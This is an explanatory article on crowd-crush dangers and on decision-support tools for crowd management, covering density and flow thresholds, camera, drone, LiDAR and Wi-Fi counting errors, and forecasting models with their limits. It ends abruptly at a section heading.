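# Decision support for crowd management at large public events, and the human factors that limit automated advice

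## How crowds become dangerous and how events are managed

Crowd management is the planning and steering of a large gathering to prevent danger. At stadiums, festivals and pilgrimages, organisers and police increasingly use software that counts the people in a space, forecasts where they will bunch up, raises alerts and sometimes recommends an action. These decision-support tools leave the decision to a person, usually in a control room that receives video, radio reports and data during the event. How much the tools improve safety depends on how well they measure and forecast, whether that person believes them, and whether he or she can get someone on the ground to act in time.

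The danger that matters most here is the crowd crush, an incident in which the pressure of bodies injures or kills people.

### How a crush kills

Most victims of a crush suffocate because the crowd squeezes them so hard that their chests cannot expand to breathe in, which is called compressive asphyxia. *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, by the engineer John Fruin (1993), attributes virtually all crowd deaths to it rather than to the trampling that news reports describe. Compressive asphyxia can leave few marks. *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* (Voucharas, Vouchara and colleagues, 2024) describes three men who died under a truck trailer, an overturned vehicle and a stone slab, with little or no injury to the bones and organs of the chest.

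Even a small group can produce dangerous force. Fruin cites an Australian test in which five people, leaning and pushing, produced 3,430 newtons, roughly the weight of 350 kilograms. Bent steel railings in several fatal incidents indicate forces above 4,500 newtons. *Pressure modelling/analysis* quotes estimates that death occurred after 15 seconds under a load of 6,227 newtons in one case, and after four to six minutes under 1,112 newtons in another. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that rescuers who start when people begin to collapse have minutes at most.

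A crush can also bring people down on top of each other, a process known as progressive collapse. The most detailed account from inside a crowd comes from the Love Parade, a dance festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died in 2010. Sieben and Seyfried (2023), in *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd*, analysed a random sample of 136 statements that visitors had given to the police. The physical effects mentioned most often were breathing problems (61 mentions) and fainting (60), and 55 passages describe waves of movement through the crowd. In a tightly packed crowd, people partly hold each other up. When someone faints or loses their footing, a hole opens, and the people at its edge have no support in front of them while the crowd behind keeps pushing. They fall in, the hole widens, and the next row follows. Only seven passages explicitly mention such a hole, though 34 describe people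 piling up. Witnesses remembered some of these falls as a slow tilting, and Sieben and Seyfried think this slowness may make the danger hard to see from outside.

It is unclear how many victims die standing. UNDRR's *Stampede or Crushing (Human)* repeats a conclusion from autopsies that people typically die upright and fall only once the pressure eases. Sieben and Seyfried treat it as an open question whether a pushing crowd can suffocate a standing person, and attribute the Duisburg deaths to falls combined with crowd waves. A camera above the crowd mostly shows heads, so either danger may be hard to see.

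### Why the back keeps pushing, and why "panic" misleads

People at the rear of a crowd are less tightly packed and can still move, while those in front are immobile and under pressure. Almost no information passes between them. Fruin notes that when the front ranks collapse, the people behind feel the crowd move forward and take it for progress. At Duisburg, some visitors walked down a ramp into the lethal part of the crowd because it did not look dangerous from the top and they saw no other way out. Even people a few metres from the worst spot, who expected a festival to be crowded, were slow to realise what was happening.

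News reports often use "stampede" or "mass panic" for both crowd rushes and crushes, which Sieben and Seyfried distinguish. In a crowd rush, people run at low or medium density, often from a real or rumoured threat. In a crush, density is very high and movement is slow. The Love Parade was a crush, and its witnesses used the word "panic" mainly for their own fear of dying. They mentioned helping others 140 times, more than any other behaviour, and aggression and climbing over people 20 times each. Sieben and Seyfried note that witnesses may prefer to remember the help, but they found no sign of systematic distortion. Selfish behaviour did occur, mostly near a staircase that looked like the only escape.

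*Saving Human Lives* (2014) argues that the words "panic" and "stampede" blame visitors and make the cause harder to understand. John Drury, who studies how crowds behave, says in RICS's *crowd control making large venues safer*, "Most crushing incidents are due to mismanagement of space." If the cause is that more people enter a space than it can hold or let through, control room staff can detect the problem much earlier than if they had to watch for fear, and they can respond by managing the entrances.

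### Density and flow

Density is the number of people per square metre in a stated area. Flow is the number of people passing a line per unit of time, usually for each metre of the line's width. Speed connects them:

flow = density × speed

When a crowd with 2 people per square metre walks at 0.7 metres per second, 1.4 people cross each metre of width every second, or 84 a minute. That is close to the maximum British stadium designers use. The Green Guide, published by the UK's Sports Grounds Safety Authority (SGSA), is the standard reference for safe capacity. SGSA's *Egress* gives the guide's maximum exit rate as 82 people per metre of width per minute on level surfaces and 66 on steps.

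People walk more slowly as crowd density rises. WA Health's *Crowd management* (2022), Western Australia's official event guidelines, puts normal walking speed at 1.5 metres per second and speed at 4 people per square metre at less than 0.5 metres per second. Flow still increases at first because the extra people outweigh the loss of speed. Past a critical density, the loss of speed is the larger effect, so flow drops when people most need to leave the space.

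Suppose a forecourt of 200 square metres holds 600 people, with 400 a minute walking in and 300 walking out. It gains 100 people a minute, so its density rises from 3 to 5 people per square metre in four minutes. In practice it would get there sooner, because fewer people can leave each minute as density rises. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, 2008) therefore advises running walkways and entrances well below their maximum capacity.

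The best-known measurements of how dense crowding reduces flow come from video of the fatal crush at Mina, near Mecca, on 12 January 2006. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen tracked pilgrims in front of a 44-metre-wide bridge entrance. Where local density passed 6 people per square metre, local flow fell by at least two-thirds, and the outflow dropped well below the inflow. At about 11:53, smooth walking gave way to stop-and-go waves. At 12:19 the crowd became what the researchers call turbulent. It threw people about in all directions, some stumbled, and those behind could not stop. The stop-and-go waves began about 26 minutes before the turbulence, but the researchers spotted them afterwards, by playing the video at ten times normal speed.

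They also proposed a warning measure, density multiplied by the variance of speed, which they called "pressure" although it is not a mechanical force. Turbulence began when this measure exceeded 0.02 per second squared. Density, flow and "pressure" are still the common hazard indicators, according to *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress* (2026).

The danger of a given density is harder to judge than the formula suggests. *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks* (2008) compares the curves in planning guidelines with measurements. Maximum flow ranges from 1.2 to 1.8 people per metre per second, and the density at which it occurs ranges from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre. Duives, Sparnaaij and colleagues (2019), in *How Many People Can Simultaneously Move Through a Pedestrian Space?*, list maximum flows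 from 0.97, for football spectators in a tunnel, to at least 3.5, for pilgrims circling the Kaaba. They found agreement that speed never rises with density and that flow has a single peak. Researchers still disagree about what happens near standstill, since experiments at such densities endanger the participants. Body size explains part of the spread. Helbing and colleagues had to multiply their Mina densities by 0.7 to match a standard European curve.

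A standing crowd can also safely be denser than a moving one, because people need room to walk. In *Crowd density*, the crowd scientist Keith Still puts the critical density for walking at roughly 2 to 4 people per square metre. His *Static crowd density (general)* gives an upper limit of 5 people per square metre for standing crowds and lists lower British guidance figures for particular uses. The table combines these figures with the Green Guide's advice on concourses, as reported in *The Impact Of Crowd Composition On Egress Performance* (2020).

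| People per m² | Moving crowd | Standing crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Comfortable; Green Guide advice for concourses is an average of no more than 2 (*The Impact Of Crowd Composition On Egress Performance*) | Comfortable; 2 is the usual UK safety limit for events (*Static crowd density (general)*) |
| 2 to 4 | Critical: flow peaks, then falls (Still) | Tight but workable under supervision; UK guidance allows 4 in a moving queue (*Static crowd density (general)*) |
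| 4 to 5 | Dangerous: speed under 0.5 m/s (WA Health) | Critical: 4.7 is the Green Guide figure for viewing areas, 5 the upper limit (*Static crowd density (general)*) |
| Above 5 | Dangerous; above 6, people often lose control and fall (WA Health) | Dangerous; at about 7 the crowd is "almost a fluid mass" (Fruin) |

The area a density figure covers matters as much as the figure itself. Helbing and colleagues found that, as a rule of thumb, peak local densities are about twice the average, so an area averaging 3 people per square metre can contain spots with 6. WA Health describes a common case in which concert crowds drift towards the stage, and the front becomes denser than the approved figure while the area as a whole still complies.

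Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025) point out in *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* that most dense crowds disperse without an accident and that the triggers of many accidents remain unclear. A tool that raises an alert at a fixed density will therefore raise many alerts for crowds that would have dispersed safely.

### Who does what at an event

The organiser, or the management of a permanent venue, has the main responsibility. SGSA's *Safety Essentials* (2023) states that the management of a British sports ground is responsible at all times for everyone present. In Western Australia the event manager has that responsibility, and local government checks that the crowd plans are adequate.

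Stewards do most of the on-site work. WA Health calls them crowd controllers and gives them the job of screening people at the entrances, watching behaviour and removing those who cause trouble. It distinguishes them from security officers, who guard property. For higher-risk events with alcohol, it recommends two crowd controllers for the first 100 visitors and one for each additional 100. It also advises organisers to decide in advance how they would stop the show.

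Police have public-order duties and powers that stewards lack, and often manage the streets outside. This division can leave police unaware of an emergency inside. According to Fruin, when nine people suffocated on a stairway at a New York gymnasium in 1991, police in the street had no contact with the security staff inside and did not know what was happening. Medical teams can revive victims of asphyxia only if they start quickly, but the only way out of a packed crowd is often over people's heads.

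The control room coordinates the groups that manage an event. Fruin recommended a centre with the widest possible view of the venue, cameras on the blind spots and pressure points, and communication links to venue staff, police, fire and medical services. Control room staff assess reports from the field and send back instructions.

All this is part of crowd management. Crowd control is different because it restricts or redirects people once a problem has begun. A management plan may include some control, such as a barrier that police can close. Fruin warned that badly handled control has caused incidents, as when police herded concertgoers into an area with no exit.

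### The crowd managers' own account

*On current crowd management practices and the need for increased situation awareness* (Martella, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how crowd managers saw their work before the present generation of tools. It draws on interviews with ten managers in the Netherlands, each from a different organisation. The organisations included a 55,000-seat stadium, a large outdoor music festival, a theme park, two railway stations and the police. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Three researchers picked out relevant passages and grouped them into 241 statement cards, then worked with a fourth colleague to sort the cards into themes without a prior hypothesis.

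The managers estimated that they put about 90% of their effort into planning, which often began six months or more ahead. A plan covered logistics (tickets, transport, barriers, staff) and a set of what-if scenarios with a response to each. The rest of their effort went into the event itself, where they tried to keep crowd density from becoming critical, because after that few options less drastic than crowd control remain.

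During the event, staff monitored the crowd by eye. Stewards judged it by experience and reported by radio, and control room staff watched camera screens, though never all of them at once. Automatic video analysis was not yet widespread. Video analysis and counts based on mobile phones both did poorly at high density, which is when managers needed them. Managers mostly used data from turnstiles and pressure sensors in barriers to plan the next event. Agencies shared what they knew face to face or by phone.

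The managers were dissatisfied with the technology they had tried, and some had rejected systems as inaccurate or incomplete. They were still open to technology, and asked for a live map of density and movement and an estimate of how soon an area would become overcrowded. The general term for this is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They also wanted better ways to steer people without force, and one imagined a traffic light for groups within a crowd.

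Martella and colleagues interviewed ten senior managers from one country about their own practice. Such a sample cannot represent the whole profession, and they call for observation in control rooms to check the interview findings. They submitted the study in December 2015, so it describes the tools of that time. They also note that many studies had modelled or measured crowds, but few had examined how control room staff decide and intervene.

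### From measurement to action

Managing a crowd involves seven steps, from measurement to action. A sensor or a steward measures how many people are in an area and how they are moving. A model or an experienced manager forecasts how the crowd will change over the next few minutes. Some tools then recommend a response, such as closing an entrance. When a value passes a threshold, the tool raises an alert. An operator watching the video or dashboard has to judge whether the alert is correct and requires a response. If so, the operator must pass it on to someone with the authority and staff to respond, who may belong to another organisation. Finally, someone has to act, for example by holding people back at a station, opening a second route or stopping the music. The lead time runs from the warning to the point after which action comes too late, so the longer an operator spends doubting an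 alert, the less time stewards have to respond.

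## Measuring a crowd: sensors, counting methods and their errors

No sensor measures crowd density directly. Software estimates the number of people from camera images or from radio signals picked up by a Wi-Fi receiver, then divides it by an area, so an error in the count or the area changes the result. If the count is 20% too low, a real density of 5 people per square metre appears as 4. A standing crowd at the upper limit would then appear to be at a density that staff can still supervise.

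### Fixed cameras

Video counting software uses one of two methods. Detection programs find individual heads and count them. Density-map programs estimate the fraction of a person in each small patch of the image and add up the fractions, so they can handle heads that are too small or too hidden to separate.

*CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) puts the average error of the best recent programs at about 48 people per image on ShanghaiTech A, a standard set of crowd photographs. Four programs from 2024 and 2025 all lie between 47.4 and 48.9, which suggests that accuracy on this benchmark has levelled off. Errors vary widely between scenes, which these averages don't show. The paper's own system is a vision-language model, which can describe a picture in words as well as count. Its average error was 9 people in sparse scenes, but above 1,000 people the error grew faster than the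 crowd.

Cameras at events usually stay in one place, so engineers can adjust the software to each camera's view. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, did this for the main square of Pamplona, Spain, during the San Fermín festival. They further trained an existing head detector on only four hand-marked images, after which its total differed from a manual count by less than 5%.

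To convert the detected heads into people per square metre, the team matched four points on the ground to a satellite image to correct for perspective, and masked out the flags and balloons that hid people. They averaged the detections over 0.4 seconds to remove flicker, which added a negligible delay. Finally, they counted the heads in windows of about 1.5 by 1.5 metres, where one missed head lowers the density by 0.44 people per square metre.

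Camera height introduces an error that is easy to overlook. The perspective correction treats everything in the picture as lying on the ground, but the picture shows heads, which are nearer to the camera and so appear further apart. Gu and colleagues corrected for this with a simple formula:

true distance = measured distance × (H − h) / H

Here H is the height of the camera and h the height of a person. Their cameras were about 16 metres up, and they took 1.73 metres as the average height of a person. Without the correction, measured distances would be 12% too long and measured density about a fifth too low, so 5 people per square metre would appear as 4. With a camera at 5 metres, leaving out the correction would more than halve the measured density.

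A low camera also looks across the crowd, so people in front hide those behind. Johansson and colleagues avoided this at Mina by mounting a camera on a 35-metre pole and pointing it almost straight down. This reduced the resolution, leaving each head with a radius of only two or three pixels. Their automatic counts typically deviated by 12% from manual counts made every ten minutes, partly because the flow changed between manual counts. Two people counting the same video disagreed by a similar amount, so the manual counts are also uncertain.

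Pilgrims' sun umbrellas were a further problem at Mina because they hid people from the camera. Each umbrella covered about 0.8 square metres. The share of people hidden is the share carrying umbrellas multiplied by this area and by the crowd density, so the error grows as the crowd gets denser. If 4% carry umbrellas, the camera misses about 6% of people at 2 per square metre and 19% at 6. Umbrellas would have the same effect at a rainy festival. Camera faults also affected the French trial of algorithmic video analysis around the 2024 Olympics.

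### Drones and LiDAR

A drone can film a crowd from above without a pole, but its height, its angle and the lighting keep changing. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie, 2026) tested how a counting model performs on footage unlike its training data. The model's average error was 14.6 people on familiar footage and 195 on new scenes with more than 291 people. The average undercount on those new scenes was also 195, so practically every error was an undercount. A control room relying on this model would have underestimated the densest crowds most.

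The team then let the model adjust itself to the incoming video, without manual counts to learn from. This halved the error in the densest scenes to 98 people, and almost all of the remaining error was undercounting. In a separate test, they degraded the video with noise, motion blur, low light and the compression needed when a drone sends pictures over a weak connection. The unadjusted model's average error rose from 74 people at the mildest setting to 112 at the most severe.

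Converting a drone count into a density requires the scale of the footage, meaning how many metres of ground each pixel covers. AllGhayth and colleagues did not have this scale, so their system could show that an area was filling up but not how many people it held per square metre.

LiDAR measures distance with pulses of laser light. The sensor times the reflections and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which software looks for clusters with the height and shape of a person. The points contain no faces, which makes LiDAR attractive where privacy is a concern. Khanfor, Zaghouani and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR for Crowd Management*, compare it with ordinary and thermal cameras:

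| | Ordinary camera | Thermal camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 50 to 150 m | 10 to 50 m | Up to 200 to 300 m |
| Darkness | Needs light or infrared lamps | Works | Works |
| Weather | Sensitive to weather and changing light | Affected by ambient heat | Degraded by heavy rain or dense fog |
| Distance | Inferred, moderate accuracy | Coarse | Measured to within centimetres |
| Cost | Low to medium | Medium | High |

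LiDAR's accurate distances remove much of the perspective problem, but a laser pulse stops at the first body it hits, so a low sensor will miss people at the back. Processing LiDAR points in real time also takes more computing power than processing video. Khanfor and colleagues list the scarcity of LiDAR crowd data as an open problem. Without shared test data, buyers cannot compare LiDAR's error in a packed crowd with the camera figures above.

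### Phone signals

Phones with Wi-Fi switched on regularly send short signals to find nearby access points, even when they are not connected to a network. *Monitoring Large Crowds With WiFi* (Determe, Azzagnuni and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can count phones from these signals. Most phones now change the address they send, to prevent tracking, so counting addresses over a long period would count the same phone repeatedly. The system therefore counts distinct addresses within a period too short for a phone to change its address. It then multiplies the count by an extrapolation factor, because some visitors have no phone or have switched Wi-Fi off, and because phones transmit at different rates.

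The extrapolation factor is the weak point. Suppose half of visitors are detectable on the day of calibration, so the system doubles its device count. At the next event, only 40% are detectable. With 10,000 people present, the receivers detect 4,000 devices and the dashboard shows 8,000 people. If the crowd occupies 2,000 square metres, the real density is 5 people per square metre, but the displayed density is 4.

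More receivers would not correct the wrong factor. Determe and colleagues show mathematically that random error shrinks, relative to the count, as the crowd grows. In the example, random error would typically shift the displayed figure by about 100 people, while the wrong factor shifts it by 2,000. Organisers can adjust the factor by comparing the device count with a camera or manual count during the event.

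Measured errors for comparable systems range from 4 to 22%. Determe and colleagues put the error of an earlier system based on the same bursts at about 14%, but its data came from 2014 to 2016, before changing addresses had become a serious obstacle. A method that locates people connected to a building's own Wi-Fi had errors of 4 to 10%, but in groups of fewer than 100. Another method, which estimates crowd size from how much bodies weaken the signal between transmitters, had errors of 14 to 22%. This weakening may also affect the burst-counting method, because its receivers may detect a smaller share of phones as the crowd becomes denser. Determe and colleagues checked their own system against camera counts for nine weeks in a university library, where counting people is much easier than at a festival.

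Delay depends partly on the connection. ULB, the Brussels university where Determe's team works, describes sensors that typically send their data to a central server over 4G, which visitors also use. If visitors overload the network, the figures may reach the control room late or not at all, so a wired or reserved connection is safer.

An event app can provide actual locations, from visitors who agree to share them. The software takes the share of app users in a zone and assumes that the same share of all visitors is there. *Smart crowds in smart cities* applies the mathematics of opinion polls to this method:

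margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people in the zone and n is the number of app users. At a Zurich festival in 2013, about 4,000 of some 300,000 people present were sharing their location at peak times. With the most cautious value of p, 0.5, *Smart crowds in smart cities* (2015) gives a margin of error of 1.55%, or 4,650 people. Over a zone of 75 by 75 metres, this margin is 0.8 people per square metre, small enough to distinguish a density of 2 from one of 4 or 6.

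Estimates for smaller areas are much less precise. A patch of 20 by 20 metres with 6 people per square metre holds 2,400 people, of whom about 32 would be app users. The same formula, with this patch's share of the crowd, gives a margin of about 2 people per square metre in either direction. The calculation also assumes that app users spread out like everyone else, which may not hold if they are younger or follow the app's programme. At one event where fewer than 1% of visitors used the app, its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with densities counted from video. The estimates rose and fell with the real density, but they could still have been consistently too high or too low.

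Mobile operators can also supply the number of phones in each cell of their network. These counts cover a whole city without new equipment, but Determe and colleagues note that the cells are sometimes too large even to estimate attendance in a single building.

### Gates and stewards

Turnstiles and ticket scanners count people as they pass, with almost no delay. Subtracting exits from entries gives the number inside, but errors accumulate. If the gates miss one person in a hundred, the total is 500 short after 50,000 arrivals, and it stays short until someone corrects it. People who leave through an uncounted exit have the opposite effect and raise the total. Ticket sales are a weaker guide because they indicate how many people may come, not how many are present.

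A gate count gives only an average density for the whole site, not the density in front of the stage. Gate counts are therefore good for enforcing a venue's total capacity, but a control room needs another source for density in particular areas.

*Smart crowds in smart cities* describes stewards' radio reports as patchy, late and of limited reliability, because staff report only now and then and each sees only a small part of the site. Camera images are more timely, but someone still has to combine dozens of views into an overall picture. Stewards, however, can report things that no sensor was designed to measure.

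### Crowd pressure

Density is also an imperfect guide to when a crowd becomes dangerous. Johansson and colleagues used video of the 2006 crush at Mina to map density, where the flow converged and where it rotated. None of these maps indicated when and where the accident would begin, and density was high almost everywhere.

Helbing and colleagues defined crowd "pressure" as density multiplied by the variance of velocity. They calculated it from 45 minutes of video, in which their software recorded more than 30 million positions and velocities with an accuracy of about 95%. They estimated density at each point by counting the people around it, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and then calculated how far velocities departed from the average. To find dangerous places, they used the variation in velocity over time at each point. The resulting pressure was highest where people stumbled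 and the accident began. To find dangerous moments, they used the variation in velocity across the whole area at each instant. The resulting pressure passed 0.02 per second squared about ten minutes before the accident and peaked as it started.

At 6 people per square metre, the threshold corresponds to velocities that typically differ from the average by only about 6 centimetres per second. Gu and colleagues, who had good cameras and a clear view, put the error of a single velocity measurement at 5 to 10 centimetres per second, so measurement noise alone could exceed the threshold.

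Two-way traffic would also exceed the threshold. If a concourse holds 2 people per square metre, with half walking in each direction at 0.7 metres per second, the formula gives about 1, fifty times the threshold, although nobody is in danger. The pilgrims at Mina were nearly all walking in the same direction.

The 0.02 figure also comes from a single accident. Video from the same place in 2005 showed lower values and no accident, which is consistent with the threshold but only weak evidence for it. Johansson and colleagues warn that the value depends on the size of the area the software averages over, and perhaps on the kind of crowd, so each site would need its own calibration. They recommend that staff watch speeded-up video instead of relying on an automatic alarm, and act by the time stop-and-go waves appear.

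AllGhayth and colleagues tried a simpler signal, the net flow of people into an area, and report that it responded to real congestion in two of six full-length drone clips. That result does not show whether the signal came early enough for a control room to act on it.

### Oscillations at San Fermín

Researchers rarely get to film a dense crowd at the same event more than once. The opening of San Fermín takes place every year on 6 July, at the same hour and in the same square, which is about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. Gu and colleagues filmed it from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, when up to about 6,000 people filled the square. Their software measured motion by comparing small sections of the picture about half a second apart and calculating how far each had shifted, so it did not need to identify or follow anyone.

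In the hour before the opening, average density rose steadily to nearly 6 people per square metre, with up to 9 in places. About 30 minutes before the opening, when the average reached 4.0 (give or take 0.5), groups of hundreds of people abruptly began to move together along roughly circular paths, taking about 18 seconds per circuit. Some groups turned clockwise and others anticlockwise. Such a group can weigh more than 10 tonnes. No music or signal set the rhythm, and people in the dense crowd were trying to protect themselves, not push.

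The period of the oscillation is proportional to the width of the space, so a circuit that takes 18 seconds in a space 23 metres wide would take about 8 seconds in one 10 metres wide. When security staff divided the crowd in two after the opening, each half oscillated faster.

Researchers do not yet agree on why crowds move in circles. In Gu and colleagues' model, people's feet push the crowd further in the direction it is already moving, while the surrounding walls push it back. The push from the feet then gradually turns away from the direction of motion, and the crowd moves in a circle. The simulation in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) produces similar circles, which take about 12 seconds, but it assumes that people lose their balance faster than they regain it.

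It is also unclear how common the oscillations are. In Nature's *Peer Review File* for the study, one referee doubted whether the findings would apply to an ordinary stadium concert. Another pointed to an experiment in which up to 600 people in a 10-by-10-metre enclosure showed no oscillations, although their density would have reached 6 per square metre.

Gu and colleagues responded by analysing video of the 2010 Love Parade and found the same circular motion, at an estimated 8 people per square metre. This persuaded the second referee that the result was more general. The evidence is still limited because the two clips last 102 and 25 seconds, the team could not correct them for perspective, and the density figure comes from a single image. The first referee praised the measurements but was still not convinced by the theory, and suggested that new arrivals and people filling small gaps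 might also start this motion.

The researchers propose monitoring the oscillations live. Unlike counting, this does not require the software to detect heads or have an accurate scale in metres. The software can also detect the rhythm while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. Monitoring would, however, require a steady view of most of the crowd, and the published analysis uses three minutes of video at a time, or about ten circuits at San Fermín. That delay is acceptable if the warning comes half an hour ahead, but not if a crowd becomes dangerous within a few minutes.

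Interpreting the signal is harder. The crowd at San Fermín oscillated in all four years, yet Gu and colleagues describe it as safe. An alert based on oscillations would have gone off about half an hour before every opening, at about the same time as an alert set at 4 people per square metre. Testing whether the oscillation alert adds anything to the density alert would require running it at many events, including ordinary concerts, and recording how often oscillations lead to people falling or struggling to breathe. Chatagnon and colleagues note that field studies of dense crowds are rare because the data are difficult to collect.

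### What density sensors leave out

A density map can show that people are gathering in front of an exit, but not that the exit is locked. The map changes only once a queue has formed, whereas a steward at the door could report the problem immediately. The same is true of a fallen barrier or a broken escalator.

Counts of the people present also exclude those still on their way. At San Fermín, police kept two entrances closed until a few minutes before noon while hundreds of people tried to get in. Gu and colleagues' density figures cover only part of the square, so they exclude these people. Forecasting models require the number of people approaching as well as the number present. The number approaching has to come from another source, such as train operators or police in the surrounding streets.

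The reason for a crowd's movement determines the response. When San Fermín opens, everyone stops and raises a red handkerchief, and then bands come out of the town hall. Anyone who knows the ceremony expects this, but software that measures motion registers only a sudden change. People running from a downpour and people running from a rumoured attack may move at the same speed in the same direction, but staff might open a shelter for the first group and would need to correct the rumour for the second.

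Vision-language models could fill some of these gaps because they can describe a scene as well as count the people in it. Farazi and colleagues suggest using them for dashboards that explain their figures to operators, but the benchmarks they used measure only counting accuracy. The models' descriptions are also limited to what the camera shows.

Distress is especially hard to detect from above, because someone who has fainted but is still upright looks like any other head. Someone who falls disappears from the head count, so the measured density can go down as the danger increases. LiDAR can detect breathing from chest movement, but in a packed crowd other bodies hide the chest. A steward at the front barrier can see a face and hear a shout, but then has to get through to the control room by radio.

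## Forecasting crowding and recommending an action

A density map shows how full an area is, but not how long staff have before it becomes too full. The Dutch crowd managers whom Martella and colleagues interviewed wanted an estimate of that time. Researchers had plenty of crowd models by then, but Wijermans, Conrado and colleagues (2016) found in *A landscape of crowd-management support* that very few had helped anyone manage a real crowd. Several Dutch cities have since given forecasts to the people who run events, and a few systems also recommend an action.

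### How much time a forecast gives

The simplest forecast subtracts the people leaving from the people entering:

time until the limit = (limit − current density) × area / (inflow − outflow)

Suppose an area of 200 square metres holds 400 people, or 2 per square metre. If 3 people enter and 2 leave each second, the area gains one person a second. After 10 minutes it holds 1,000 people, or 5 per square metre, the upper limit for a standing crowd. If outflow is a quarter lower, at 1.5 people a second, the area reaches that limit in 6 minutes 40 seconds, which is a third less time.

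Staff cannot use all of that time. If the gate is 100 metres away and people walk at 1 metre per second, those who have already passed it keep arriving for 100 seconds after it closes. The lead time therefore ends 100 seconds before the area is full. Suppose also that the operator takes one minute to check the video and two minutes to reach someone authorised to close the gate, and that stewards then take two minutes to close it.

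| | 2 people leave per second | 1.5 people leave per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time until 5 people per m² | 10 min | 6 min 40 s |
| Lead time for closing the gate | 8 min 20 s | 5 min |
| Time to check, decide and close | 5 min | 5 min |
| Lead time remaining | 3 min 20 s | None |

The five minutes are an assumption, but a modest one if the operator and the stewards work for different organisations. A tool that waits until density reaches 4 people per square metre would be too late in both cases, because the area would then be 3 minutes 20 seconds from the limit in one case and 2 minutes 13 seconds in the other.

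Sending more staff takes longer than closing a gate. In *Predicting and preventing crowds*, an interview from the Mobility Innovation Centre Delft (MICD), the traffic scientist Serge Hoogendoorn estimates that extra staff usually need at least 15 minutes to reach a busy spot. To have them in place in time, a control room has to call them before the ten-minute example begins.

The formula is also sensitive to counting errors, because it uses the small difference between two larger numbers. If the sensors miss a tenth of the people entering, the software records 2.7 per second instead of 3. It then forecasts a little over 14 minutes instead of 10.

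Its other weakness is that it keeps both rates constant, although they can change when a train arrives, a concert ends, or the crowd becomes so dense that fewer people can get out. Forecasting tools therefore try to predict how the rates will change, either by learning from earlier counts or by simulating the people in the area.

### Learning from earlier counts

Many of the learned forecasts use gradient boosting. The software first builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on inputs such as the hour, the temperature and yesterday's count. It then builds a second tree to predict the first tree's errors, another to predict the errors that remain, and adds the trees' predictions together. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are three versions of this method. The main alternative is a neural network that carries information forward from earlier hours.

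In *Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Multi-Horizon Crowd Forecasting*, Hari, Daamen and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of model at Scheveningen, The Hague's busy seaside resort. They used hourly counts for 17 locations from April 2021 to November 2023, which a company had derived from smartphones, along with weather and calendar data. They trained the models on the first 80% of the period and tested them on the rest, from 8 May 2023 onward.

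They compared the models with a naive forecast that repeats the count from the same hour a day or a week earlier. The table also gives R², the share of the variation in the counts that a forecast accounts for. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that always predicts the average count scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

| Location and horizon | Average error, best trained model | Average error, naive forecast | R², trained and naive |
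|---|---|---|---|
| All of Scheveningen, 1 day | 714 people | 1,129 people | 0.74 and 0.23 |
| All of Scheveningen, 7 days | 892 people | 1,208 people | 0.65 and 0.21 |
| Central Boulevard, 1 day | 689 people | 938 people | 0.58 and 0.05 |
| Beach Stadium, 1 day | 36 people | 31 people | −0.07 and −0.76 |
| Beach Stadium, 7 days | 35 people | 25 people | −0.11 and −0.25 |

For the resort as a whole, the trained models are clearly better, and even 30 days ahead the best one has an R² of 0.64. That is good enough to decide how many stewards to book for a sunny Saturday, but the forecast is still rough, because an error of 714 people is about half the average count. Hari and colleagues also chose the best model for each location by its results on the test data, so the figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy.

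The Beach Stadium matters more for event safety, but the models failed there. Repeating last week's figure gave a smaller average error than any trained model. The stadium is nearly empty most of the time, with an average of 23 people, but the count once reached 3,593. Hari and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing event calendar. The inputs included the weather and public holidays, but nothing to indicate a concert.

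An hourly count also cannot show a surge that lasts ten minutes. The researchers use "short-term forecasting" to mean forecasting a day ahead, which helps with staffing but would not have warned anyone in the worked example.

#### Events without a history

SAIL, a nautical festival in Amsterdam, takes place every five years, so a model has almost no earlier counts to learn from. In *Short-term crowd forecasting for SAIL2025*, Daamen, Hari and colleagues (2026) built a model that learned only from live sensor, weather and event data during the festival. They retrained a LightGBM model at intervals and corrected its output in real time with a Kalman filter, a method that adjusts each estimate according to the latest error. The system forecast counts four hours ahead, with a range meant to contain the real count 90% of the time.

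To get such a range, the software first predicts a lower and an upper bound. It then checks how far the real counts fell outside these bounds in data it has not trained on, and widens or narrows the range accordingly. In *Probabilistic time-series crowd forecasting at Hague Beach, the Netherlands*, Hari, Daamen and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on 14-day forecasts. The corrected ranges contained close to the intended share of counts and were narrower than those from a simpler correction.

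A range is more useful to a control room than a single number. If the forecast for a square is 3,000 people and the upper bound is 5,000, staff can prepare for 5,000. But one count in ten falls outside a 90% range, and these misses may cluster in the few unusually busy hours, because the software has the fewest examples of them.

*Evaluating Crowd Flow Forecasting Algorithms for Indoor Pedestrian Spaces* (Mai, Duives and colleagues, 2025) tested how well learned models coped with situations they had not been trained on. Real data from emergencies are scarce, so the researchers simulated a wide range of situations. All of the models performed poorly on the unfamiliar ones. The size of the error may not carry over to a real building because the crowds were simulated, but poor performance is what one would expect, since a model trained only on orderly events has little basis for predicting an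 evacuation.

### The Crowd Safety Manager

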